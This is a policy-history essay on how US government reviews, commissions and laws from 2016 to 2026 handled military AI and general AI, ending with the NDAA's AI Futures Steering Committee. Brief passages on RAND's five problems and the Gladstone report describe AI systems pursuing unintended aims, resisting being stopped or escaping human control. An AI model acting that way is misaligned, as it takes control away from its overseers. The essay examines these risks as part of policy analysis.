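| Radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies | The United States proposed international control of atomic energy and gave its president sole authority to order a nuclear attack | Pay for long-term strategic analysis |
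| Some arms races are unavoidable, but governments can manage them | An 1899 ban on bombing from the air did not prevent air warfare in the First World War | Study which uses of AI treaties should restrict |
| Governments must both promote and restrain commerce | Britain sold the Soviet Union jet engines, which it copied for the fighters it built for the Korean War | Strengthen links between intelligence agencies and AI companies |
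| Safety needs formal goals and enough money | Officials traded safety against performance in all four cases | Set up AI safety organisations and fund research on fail-safe systems |
| The national interest changes with the technology | The United States gave up biological weapons | Favour research that gives a lasting advantage or reduces major risks |

The eleven recommendations also included spending heavily on ways to attack and defend AI systems, and having two government agencies look for technical defences against forged audio and video. An agency could start most of these within a year. Allen and Chan used the long term mainly as a reason to act soon, so their study was of more practical use than Daniels and Chang's.

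### Biological weapons, from history to recommendation

The last lesson in the table is the least obvious, and the case it comes from shows how the method works and where it can go wrong.

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the 1960s it had stockpiled them and was testing them over the Pacific. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give them up and destroy its stockpile. Three years later the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them.

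Nixon's decision was partly military. Officials doubted that the weapons were very useful, since germs act slowly and may spread to one's own side, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied the White House, also made a strategic argument, warning that the American programme was pioneering a cheap weapon that others could easily copy. The United States already had the world's most expensive bombers and missiles, so it had nothing to gain from showing poorer enemies how to kill as many people for much less money.

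Allen and Chan emphasised this second argument. As biological weapons became cheaper and simpler, America's interest changed from developing them to discouraging everyone from having them. The general lesson is that a rich and technically advanced country should prefer military technologies that are expensive and difficult. Their example of success was stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. The first American stealth fighter flew in 1981, and China and Russia took more than thirty years to bring their own into service.

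Officials could apply this lesson to AI by asking how soon a much poorer enemy could have the same thing if a proposed research project works. By that test, a cheap drone that recognises faces and explodes is a bad investment even if it would be useful next year, while a system that depends on huge amounts of classified data and computing power is a better one. Allen and Chan therefore advised the Pentagon to prioritise research that offers a sustainable advantage or reduces key risks. They also wanted the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the State Department to study which uses of AI the country should try to restrict by treaty.

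But the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty made no provision for inspections, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation only in 1992. American restraint may well have slowed the spread of the weapons to weaker countries, but it did not stop America's main rival. Anyone who thinks AI is even harder to monitor could use the same case to argue against relying on treaties.

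Nixon could also close the laboratories by order because the government owned them, an advantage no president has with AI. In 2017 private companies were spending far more on AI than the US government, as Allen and Chan pointed out, so an official who refused to fund a dangerous line of research could not be confident that it would stop.

### Wargames and the example of RAND

Allen and Chan's first recommendation was that the Pentagon hold wargames about AI to discover potentially disruptive military innovations. In these exercises, people play commanders or political leaders on opposing sides. Nextgov presented the recommendation more narrowly, as a way to forestall attacks by adversaries such as China.

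A wargame suits that purpose because the players are trying to beat each other, and a losing player has a reason to use a new weapon in a way its designers did not intend. In the 1920s, when the US Navy had only one small experimental aircraft carrier, officers at the Naval War College played out carrier battles and began to learn how to use such ships long before the Navy could build many. But players can act only on possibilities that they or the organisers have thought of.

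Allen and Chan modelled their second recommendation, the programme of long-term strategic analysis, on the RAND Corporation's nuclear weapons research in the early Cold War. The US Air Force and its predecessor had created RAND as a research organisation. The best-known example of its work shows what the official studies of AI were missing. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose overseas bases for its bombers, which was largely a question about cost. The mathematician Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues studied what a surprise attack would do to those bases, and found that the Soviet Union could destroy much of the bomber force on the ground. They advised the Air Force to keep its bombers in the United States and use the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. Their work helped to persuade American strategists that a nuclear force deters an enemy only if it can survive being attacked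 first.

Wohlstetter's sponsor asked about buildings and fuel, and those instructions were about as narrow as the ones Kendall gave the Defense Science Board. But Wohlstetter's group had several years and was free to change the question, while the board's task force met for a few weeks in total. Narrow instructions make a long-term study less likely, but time and independence also matter, and Allen and Chan were asking for funding that would have provided both.

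They suggested questions for such a programme, including how the government could tell that general AI was near. White House officials had left this question open when they asked for milestones to be monitored without settling which ones would matter. Answering it required choosing the signs in advance and writing down what the government would do on seeing them. That is work for strategists as much as for computer scientists, and no public official study from 2016 or 2017 attempted it.

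### How much can four cases support?

Allen and Chan chose their four cases because each technology had proved transformative, and they wanted to see how the government had coped. Because they included only successes, their study cannot show how often a promising technology turns out to be transformative. Officials have also had high hopes for technologies that failed. For example, the United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961.

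Allen and Chan studied only technologies that proved very important, so their cases cannot establish that AI will be as important as nuclear weapons. That claim needed separate evidence, and they had some in the recent progress of machine learning and its possible uses. The cases can help show what a government should do if AI does prove that important, and for that purpose it makes sense to study only technologies that did. Allen and Chan's advice was therefore better supported than their claim that AI's effects would be at least as large as those of the earlier technologies.

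A harder objection is that AI may not be comparable to a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that a wider AI race could include an arms race in its military uses. AI's cost and complexity vary with its use, while those of biological weapons and stealth aircraft are roughly fixed for each. A policy that suits exploding drones may be useless for forged video or the analysis of satellite images.

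Allen and Chan partly avoided this by using four very different cases instead of nuclear weapons alone. The other three, aerospace, computer networks and biotechnology, all have large civilian industries. But the cases suggest different lessons, so someone has to decide which of them a given use of AI resembles. The five features they compared are the best guide they offered, and an official would have to apply them to one use at a time. Daniels and Chang's comparison with the Industrial Revolution fits a general-purpose technology better, but it yields much vaguer advice, since no government managed the Industrial Revolution the way the US government managed nuclear weapons.

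Despite these faults, it is not clear what Allen and Chan could have used instead of historical cases. Nobody has data on the future, and experts had a poor record of forecasting AI, as AlphaGo had just shown. History at least records what officials did when they had to act before they understood a technology, and which of their assumptions proved wrong. RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also used historical case studies, but combined them with its own review of the Pentagon's AI investments.

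Allen and Chan's treatment of general AI was closer to that of the studies they criticised than their complaint suggests. They too thought it was probably several decades away. They wanted the government to look for signs of it, but otherwise gave it little space. Like the other studies, theirs barely addressed what the United States should do if a rival built general AI first.

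## Did later American reviews of military AI widen the horizon?

A year after Allen and Chan published, Congress came close to ordering the long-term analysis they wanted. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2019, the annual law that sets defence policy, it told the Pentagon's senior AI official to study "past and current advances in artificial intelligence and the future of the discipline". It also used the same law to create an independent commission on AI and national security. Both reviews assumed AI was important and focused mostly on how the government should adopt it.

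### How RAND's question became narrower

In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked RAND to carry out the study. He ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had just set up to spread the use of AI. In January, RAND researchers met the congressional staff who had drafted the law.

The law seemed to call for a comparison of the Pentagon with its rivals, but the staffers said they wanted a review of the Pentagon's own readiness to build and buy AI. They already had enough reports on the technology and its military uses, though they thought some "myth busting" might help. RAND's team settled on objectives that no longer included the future of the discipline. The three objectives were to assess the state of AI relevant to the Pentagon and correct misconceptions, to assess the Pentagon's readiness, and to recommend improvements.

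The staffers wanted something they could use, and the law asked for "near-term actionable recommendations". RAND also had only about nine months to do the work, even with an extension to the deadline, which Congress had set at one year from the signing of the law. Nobody seems to have decided that long-term effects were unimportant.

During those months, the team interviewed people about the Pentagon as it was at the time. It held 59 interviews in the Pentagon and the armed forces, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. It also wrote six case studies of the Pentagon's past experience with AI and other technologies, and reviewed current AI spending in a non-public annex. Frank Kendall, who had commissioned the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy five years earlier, was one of the report's reviewers.

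### When RAND expected results

RAND looked beyond five years. Its researchers sorted military uses of AI by how much control the Pentagon has over the setting, how plentiful data and computing power are, how fast decisions must be, and how much damage a mistake would do. They then estimated when money invested in 2019 would lead to use across the Pentagon, rather than demonstrations and trials.

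| Type of use | Typical conditions | Examples | Expected wide use, counted from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Controlled setting, ample data, slow decisions, mistakes that people can put right | Personnel systems, finance, health records | Within five years |
| Mission support | Between the other two | Project Maven, which searches drone video for objects of interest; logistics planning | Five to ten years |
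| Operational | Hostile and changing setting, scarce data, fast decisions, grave mistakes | Patriot air defence missiles, the Navy's Aegis combat system | More than ten years |

Patriot and Aegis were in service long before 2019, so the estimates apply to new systems that use recent methods such as deep learning. RAND called the estimates a rough rule of thumb and expected some systems to arrive sooner, for example in electronic warfare.

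The delays came partly from a mismatch between commercial products and military needs. Commercial search programs are designed for high precision, so most of what they flag is correct. An analyst searching satellite images for missile launchers cares more about recall, the share of all launchers that the program finds. Suppose there are 100 launchers. A program that flags 40 objects, 38 of them launchers, has a precision of 95% but a recall of only 38%. Another that flags 300 objects, 95 of them launchers, has a precision of about 32% and a recall of 95%. With the second program, the analyst would have to discard 205 false alarms but would miss five launchers instead of 62.

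Commercial systems also tend to rely on a good connection to a data centre, which a unit in combat may not have. RAND thought that testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and performed well, much as JASON had found two years earlier. Some companies told the RAND team that they monitored their systems in operation instead of proving beforehand that they would work. RAND pointed out that this helps only if someone can spot a failure early, limit the damage and switch the system off, all of which may be impossible on a ship under missile attack.

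These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but RAND's long-term estimates cover only how long the Pentagon would take to make wide use of the AI available in 2019. They don't cover what AI might be able to do by 2029, or what rivals might do with it.

RAND's researchers knew this was a limitation. They warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict, noting that most of the field had given up on neural networks in the late 1990s before a small group revived them around 2006. They concluded that the Pentagon should keep an open mind and pay for basic research. This was sensible, but it leaves a planner with little to do if a breakthrough comes. The chapter on the state of AI does not discuss general AI. The team also did not examine whether AI would transform the Pentagon. It took that as one of its starting assumptions and, in effect, studied the Pentagon's ability to buy the technology.

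### One sentence for Congress

The Congressional Research Service also published a report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), the same title as Allen and Chan's study. The service briefs members of Congress from both parties and does not recommend policies, so its analysts organised the report around decisions that Congress might face, such as how much to spend on military AI, whether to restrict autonomous weapons, how to stop foreign companies from buying sensitive technology, and whether anyone in government should set safety standards for AI.

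This approach sets no time limit, but it favours questions Congress could soon vote on. The analysts classed every existing system as narrow and gave general AI one sentence, reporting that experts generally thought it was "many decades" away. They defined general AI by its breadth, as the White House had in 2016. "Many decades" is a more confident forecast than the White House's, which covered only the next 20 years.

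The Congressional Research Service was more open-minded about the size of AI's effects. It reported, without saying who was right, that a few analysts expected AI to have little effect on combat, while more expected at least gradual change and possibly a revolution.

The service's analysts revised the report in November 2019 and November 2020. They updated the programmes, budgets and laws, but kept the sentence saying that general AI was many decades away. The last revision came about six months after OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple computer code without separate training for each task. GPT-3 might have led someone to check whether the experts still agreed, although one model was not proof that general AI was near.

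### A commission with a wider mandate

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had more freedom than RAND or the congressional analysts. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce appointed its fifteen commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commission's task was to recommend how to advance AI to "comprehensively address" the country's security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* records that the law defined AI broadly, including systems "designed to think or act like a human". These instructions did not prevent the commissioners from studying general AI or the 2040s.

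The commission worked for two years and set targets that were only a few years away. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, four years after it finished its work. For the Pentagon, this meant having the data, computing, trained staff and other foundations needed to use AI widely. VentureBeat noted a slightly later target, a recommendation that the intelligence agencies try to fully automate many tasks by 2030, the year by which China planned to lead the world in AI.

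The commissioners expected large changes in that time. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) compared AI with electricity and predicted that it would transform every part of military affairs. They expected data, computing power and algorithms to matter more in battle and the size of an army to matter less. This is close to what Daniels and Chang argued in the same year, and it meets Allen and Chan's standard for a transformative effect. The commissioners also thought that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. So the charge that officials had ignored AI's most transformative uses no longer held, at least for this commission, although most of its deadlines fell within five years.

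### What the commission wrote about general AI

In the January draft, NSCAI gave general AI a paragraph. The commissioners described it as an attempt to extend AI beyond narrow areas of expertise, and reported that researchers disagreed about whether this would require particular breakthroughs or would come from steadily broadening AI. They expected general AI to affect the economy, society and security enormously if anyone achieved it. They considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought the United States should still study general AI and work towards it.

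This is more favorable to general AI than JASON's 2017 advice to keep spending on it modest. But the commissioners gave no source or argument for their estimate of "decades". They also did not discuss how the government could tell that the estimate was wrong, or what it should do if China developed general AI first, though a security commission might have had something to add on these questions.

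The commissioners' final report, published in March, still included general AI. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the report's plan for research, lists it last among eleven priorities. The commissioners wanted researchers to work on machines that learn efficiently without labelled examples, use common sense, reason about causes, assess and control themselves, and apply what they learn in one task to another. They proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from about $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion in 2026. They also proposed five-year grants of about $5.5 million each for leading researchers, who could pursue large ideas without promising results. This was a serious long-term commitment to research, but like the 2016 research plan, it focused on producing advances and had little to do with preparing for their effects.

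The commissioners said they chose the eleven areas for being important but possibly unable to attract much private investment. That reason looks odd, because the draft's only evidence that anyone was pursuing general AI was two articles about companies doing so. If companies were likely to build general AI first, the government needed a way to follow their progress and some idea of what to ask of them at least as much as it needed more grants for universities.

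NSCAI also admitted that forecasting AI is difficult, and gave recent progress in language as an example of something few people had predicted five years earlier. But in the introduction to their draft, the commissioners wrote that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", because officials could see how research would turn into applications before they had to deal with all the consequences. That is reasonable for cheap drones or forged video, since the underlying methods already existed, but much weaker for advances that few people predict, like the progress in language.

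### A twenty-year view that was mostly about other things

In 2021 the government also published *Global Trends 2040*, a study designed to cover the next twenty years. It was the seventh edition of a report that the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US intelligence agencies, has produced every four years since 1997. The council intended it to help a new administration think about strategy and did not claim to predict particular events.

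Global Trends 2040 began with slow changes for which data were available, moved on to less certain developments in societies, states and the international system, and ended with five scenarios for 2040. The slow changes were in population, the environment, the economy and technology, and AI was one of several technologies covered. The report expected AI to affect most areas of life by 2040. It also included runaway AI in a short list of threats to human survival, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and noted that such events are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

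None of the five scenarios depends on general AI. They describe a revival of democracy, a disorderly world with no effective leader, rivalry between the United States and China alongside continued trade, a world of separate blocs, and a food crisis that forces countries to cooperate. Technology matters most in the democratic revival. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) called this the one optimistic scenario and noted that it relies on innovation in open societies to produce economic growth. The analysts did not work out what would happen if one country gained a decisive lead in AI or lost control of it.

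The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* recalled that editions before COVID-19 had forecast new diseases and even imagined pandemics, but had lacked a full picture of how much disruption one could cause. Although a study of the whole world over twenty years can't give every subject a scenario, the pandemic had just shown how little it helps to put a danger on a list. Runaway AI still had roughly the same place in the 2021 edition that pandemics had in earlier ones. In 2025 the government closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*, so the council has not had a chance to correct this.

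### Speed and oversight in 2026

By 2026 the Pentagon had issued three AI strategies. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a 2023 strategy replaced the one from 2018. The secretary of defence issued the third, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, in January 2026.

In October, the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarised the new strategy as an effort to speed up adoption. The secretary wanted the armed forces to become "AI first" and to work as if the country were at war. He set new timelines for development and told officials to measure what each new capability did for military missions. This was an improvement on the 2018 strategy, which RAND had criticised for lacking such measures. He also wanted AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This could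 cause disputes with the models' developers, and it suggests that the Pentagon now depended on general-purpose commercial systems. The GAO's summary contains no plan for general AI and no long-term assessment of how AI might change the balance of power.

The GAO also had a narrow task. A Senate committee had asked it to check how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI, a set of principles and procedures meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon told the GAO that it had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The cases the GAO examined included software that recognises targets automatically and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The count gives little indication of how important each use is, but it shows that the Pentagon was already using AI rather than only preparing for it.

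The Pentagon's oversight of AI had not kept up with its ambitions. Oliverio (2026), reporting on an audit in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, found that the responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the same audit, added that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that working together would have helped to solve problems they had in those months.

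The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. RAND had warned in 2019 that monitoring was a poor substitute for testing in many military uses. Ten cases out of 378 are too few to describe the whole department.

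The audit gives some idea of how the Pentagon did against the commission's 2025 target, though it was not a test of that target. The commissioners had wanted a trained workforce as part of the foundations. In an earlier review, the GAO had told the Pentagon to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. The Pentagon planned to assign job codes to its AI staff by September 2026. It is hard to call the Pentagon ready for AI before it knows which of its employees work on it. The four-year target proved ambitious enough for the administrative work, but that does not settle whether it looked far enough ahead for the technology.

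### The horizons compared

| Review | Task | Horizon | Treatment of general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 2018 to 2020 | Explain decisions about military AI to Congress | None set; mostly current programmes and laws | "Many decades" away |
| RAND, 2019 | Assess the Pentagon's readiness for AI | More than ten years, for the spread of existing methods | Not discussed in its assessment of the technology |
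| NSCAI, 2021 | Recommend how to advance AI for national security | Mainly 2025 to 2030 | Decades away in the draft; a research priority in the final report |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Help a new administration think about strategy | Twenty years | Runaway AI listed as a danger; no scenario about general AI |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Speed up military use of AI | Immediate | None in the GAO's summary |
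| GAO, October 2026 | Check the use of responsible AI guidance | The present | Outside its task |

Some of these reviews did widen the horizon, either by looking further ahead or by considering larger changes, but none did both. RAND looked more than ten years ahead but expected existing methods to spread slowly. The commission expected AI to change the sources of military power, but set most of its deadlines within the decade. The intelligence analysts looked twenty years ahead but wrote mainly about other subjects. Allen and Chan had asked for a detailed, long-term account of how AI might transform national security, and none of the six reviews provided one.

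The instructions given to each review explain much of this, as they did in 2016, but they do not explain why the commission left the security consequences of general AI almost unexamined. It had a broad mandate, two years and a large staff, and its members took general AI seriously enough to want the government to fund it. Nor did the horizon widen steadily after that, since the 2026 documents looked less far ahead than the commission had in 2021, even though AI had become far more capable. The GAO, as an auditor, had to examine what exists, but the secretary of defence could have chosen a longer view. By then, other parts of the government had begun to study general AI, which may have made it easier for people working on adoption to leave the subject to them.

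## How did general AI become a subject of official security study?

In late 2022, around when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department paid a four-person company called Gladstone AI $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. The contract came from the department's non-proliferation bureau, which works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Officials there worried that people might use AI as a weapon and that its makers might fail to control it. The State Department wanted to know what advanced AI could do to the world, whereas JASON's sponsor had asked in 2016 how close the science was to general AI.

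### Gladstone's action plan

Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall published *Defense in Depth* in early 2024, after spending more than a year interviewing over 200 people, including officials, security experts and employees of leading AI companies. They concluded that advanced and general AI could destabilise the world much as nuclear weapons had, and that in the worst case an AI system beyond human control could cause human extinction.

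They proposed temporary safeguards, more research on AI safety, a new regulator and eventually an international agreement. They also wanted the government to set up an early-warning system for general AI and to write contingency plans for particular scenarios. In 2016 White House officials had asked only for someone to watch for milestones.

Their most controversial proposal was to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. As an example, they suggested a limit just above the amount used for the best models of the day, such as GPT-4. Greg Allen told *Time* that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt this. He pointed out that existing policy used computing thresholds to decide which companies had to report on their work, not to forbid it.

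A fixed limit on computing also gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer who stays within the limit could build a model that would have needed eight times the limit when it was set. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies.

The evidence also has problems. Much of it came from anonymous employees, so outsiders can't check it, and people worried about AI were probably more willing to talk to a company that studies its dangers. Some of these employees privately put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The Gladstone team warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but even if the highest estimate was right, there was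 an 80% chance that none would. Beall had also left to run a political fund-raising group that campaigned on AI safety and launched on the day the report came out. This gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the analysis, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

The State Department did not endorse the plan, which carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. The plan matters mainly because officials had paid for a study about general AI, rather than one that set the subject aside in a paragraph.

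### The memorandum of October 2024

President Joe Biden brought the most advanced AI into security policy on 24 October 2024, when he signed National Security Memorandum 25. It dealt with "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems that perform close to the best available. He gave the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before their public release. The testers were to look for abilities that might threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or automating the development of other dangerous models.

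If AI can do much of the work of building better AI, progress could become much faster than past trends suggest. Testing for that ability is a sensible way to get some warning of general AI without predicting when it will arrive.

Biden also ordered an economic assessment of how strong America's AI industry was compared with its rivals and what might threaten its position. Allen and Chan had raised a similar question about economic superiority. The assessment was due in April 2025, three months after he left office.

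President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum, along with its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that AI would be "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, but his orders are mostly about getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, with most deadlines set at 90 or 120 days.

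Some of his orders have longer-term value. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, and told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. Three days earlier, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), he had set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, so he kept the idea of testing in some form. But he did not order a study of where AI might be in ten years. General AI does not appear in the unclassified text, though he also ordered a classified annex, which may cover more.

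### A Manhattan Project for general AI

In November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed his memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a much bolder proposal. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of economic relations with China. Its top recommendation that year was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI suppliers its highest priority rating, which puts their orders ahead of others.

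The commissioners were right that general AI could matter enormously to the balance of power, and they were among the first official advisers to draw a large conclusion from this. But in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) argued that the commission had not shown that China's government was racing to build general AI. China certainly wanted to lead the world in AI and was spending heavily on chips and research, but a country can do that to get better factories, weapons and surveillance without making general AI a national goal.

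This gap in the evidence matters because the recommendation could have helped create the race it assumed. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was secret, a public programme to win a decisive advantage would give China a strong reason to start its own. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rivals to respond to such a project with spying, sabotage or worse, because those rivals could not risk letting it succeed. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, so he took AI competition seriously.

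The commission also set a very high bar for general AI, describing systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A government could spend years and a great deal of money trying to reach that standard while a system well short of it was already changing the military balance.

### RAND's five problems

The commission had recommended a programme before anyone in government had worked out what general AI would mean for security. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (February 2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND tried to set out the questions a strategy would have to answer. They did not try to forecast when general AI would arrive, but thought it was plausible and uncertain enough that the government should prepare.

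Their first problem was a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives whoever gets it first a sudden and decisive advantage. One example was a cyberattack that could destroy an enemy's ability to strike back. A government that believed such a weapon was possible would want to get it first and would fear a rival doing so.

The second is a slower shift in power. Mitre and Predd noted that new technology has rarely won wars by itself, and that its effect depends largely on how well institutions adopt it. General AI might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, or make large numbers of cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. It might also damage a country's economy or politics, for example if machines replaced workers so quickly that output soared while wages collapsed.

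The third is that general AI could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. Instructions for making a pathogen are of limited use to someone who can't tell why an experiment failed. An AI acting as a patient expert tutor could explain what went wrong and suggest what to try next.

The fourth concerns AI with its own agency. People might hand over so many decisions that they no longer understand or control the results, or a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend and resist being stopped. JASON had included independent goals in one of its definitions of general AI. RAND's researchers treated them as one possible danger among several, so a planner could take general AI seriously without first deciding whether machines would have goals.

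The fifth is instability, both on the way to general AI and afterwards. Countries might take dangerous risks to win a race, or attack a rival that seemed about to win. They might do this even if general AI was not close, as long as their leaders believed it was.

Mitre raised these problems before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025, using the example of a million expert programmers. The United States employs fewer than two million software developers, and most of them are not experts. A company would suddenly have the equivalent of a million experts if it could run a million copies of an AI that programmed as well as the country's best developers.

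The government would have to find out quickly whether those programmers could break into any network in the world, and whether they could repair the country's own networks before someone else attacked them. The company could also set them to work on better AI, which might greatly extend a lead of a few months. Thousands of experienced people might lose their jobs. A thief who copied the model would have a million programmers too, if he had enough chips to run them. Someone would have to check what the programmers were writing, although no human team could read it all. A rival government that learned of this would have to decide whether to negotiate, steal the model or attack the data centre.

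Addressing some of these problems can make others worse. Running the project in secret makes theft harder but makes rivals more nervous, and moving fast to get a weapon first leaves less time to make sure people can control it. RAND's researchers used the five problems to test strategies, looking at which problems each strategy would solve and which it would worsen. By that standard, the commission's Manhattan Project mainly addressed the wonder weapon problem, and it risked increasing instability.

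The framework contains no probabilities, so an official can't use it alone to decide how much to spend on each problem. But it was a much better set of questions for an official study than those the Pentagon had given its advisers in 2014 and 2016.

### From "AGI" to "AI futures"

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre. On 31 July 2025 he introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. Congress included a revised version as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The revised version renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

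Other changes were more important than the name. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lists six duties, while Rounds had listed five.

| Duty under section 1535 | Nearest duty in Rounds's bill | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including general AI | None | New |
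| Analyse the forecast path of AI models and supporting technologies over several time horizons | Analyse their current path towards general AI | Looks further ahead |
| Assess how adversaries may use AI over various time horizons, including any pursuit of general AI | Assess adversaries' path towards general AI | Covers other AI too |
| Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI in Pentagon networks might affect future commanders | Analyse the military applications and implications of general AI | Narrower |
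| Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI | Develop a strategy for adopting general AI | More on oversight, less on finance |
| Analyse threats from adversaries' advanced AI, including general AI, and develop defences | Do the same for general AI alone | Covers other AI too |

The law requires a more forward-looking study than the bill did. Rounds wanted an analysis of the "current trajectory" of AI, which a committee could have provided by describing the present, as JASON had. Congress asked for forecasts over several periods and a policy for systems that do not yet exist. The committee must consider AI models, chips, data centres and less fashionable routes to general AI, such as neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.

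Congress also asked for more on human control than Rounds, who had asked only for "ethical and policy guardrails". The committee's strategy must set ethical, policy and technical limits that keep people involved in decisions, and assess whether people can override AI systems. Rounds had also wanted the committee to consider loans, purchase commitments and partnerships with companies as ways to obtain general AI. Congress instead asked for an estimate of the money, people and infrastructure that AI will need.

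But Congress dropped Rounds's definition of general AI. He had defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". That is much easier to meet than the review commission's definition, and the best models of late 2026 arguably meet Rounds's already. Section 1535 mentions general AI in four of its six duties without defining it, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the subject.

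The other two duties, on commanders and on the adoption strategy, concern "advanced or general purpose" AI. Companies already sell general-purpose AI, so the committee could meet both requirements by studying the chatbots and agents that the Pentagon uses today. The broader term lets members start work without agreeing on whether general AI is coming, but it also makes it easy for them to avoid the subject.

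The terminology has since become even less helpful. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. He defined the new term to cover the same systems as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office accordingly, without changing its mission. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but in official documents the term can now refer to any AI system, including routine office software.

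### Who sits on the committee

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior military officer) co-chair the committee. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for research, intelligence, the budget and equipment purchases. The secretary of defence can add others from the department.

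These people can change what the Pentagon buys and how it organises its forces, which neither the Defense Science Board nor JASON could do. If they agreed that general AI required a large change, they would have a good chance of making it. Allen and Chan's examples of transformative effects, such as creating a separate air force, are roughly this kind of decision.

The list leaves out the under secretary for policy, whose office deals with strategy, alliances and arms control. This is strange for a committee on the future of military competition, although the secretary could correct it. Congress also does not require a member from the State, Treasury or Commerce Departments.

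Senior people also have very little time. In their Institute for Law & AI analysis *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) pointed out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. They thought members might send subordinates, who would write a report that satisfied Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. The committee only has to meet once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due.

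### Has the committee met?

Congress told the secretary to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether he had done so or whether the committee had met, and there still appears to be none in early December. The Pentagon did not have to announce either event, so the committee may have been working quietly for months, or it may not exist.

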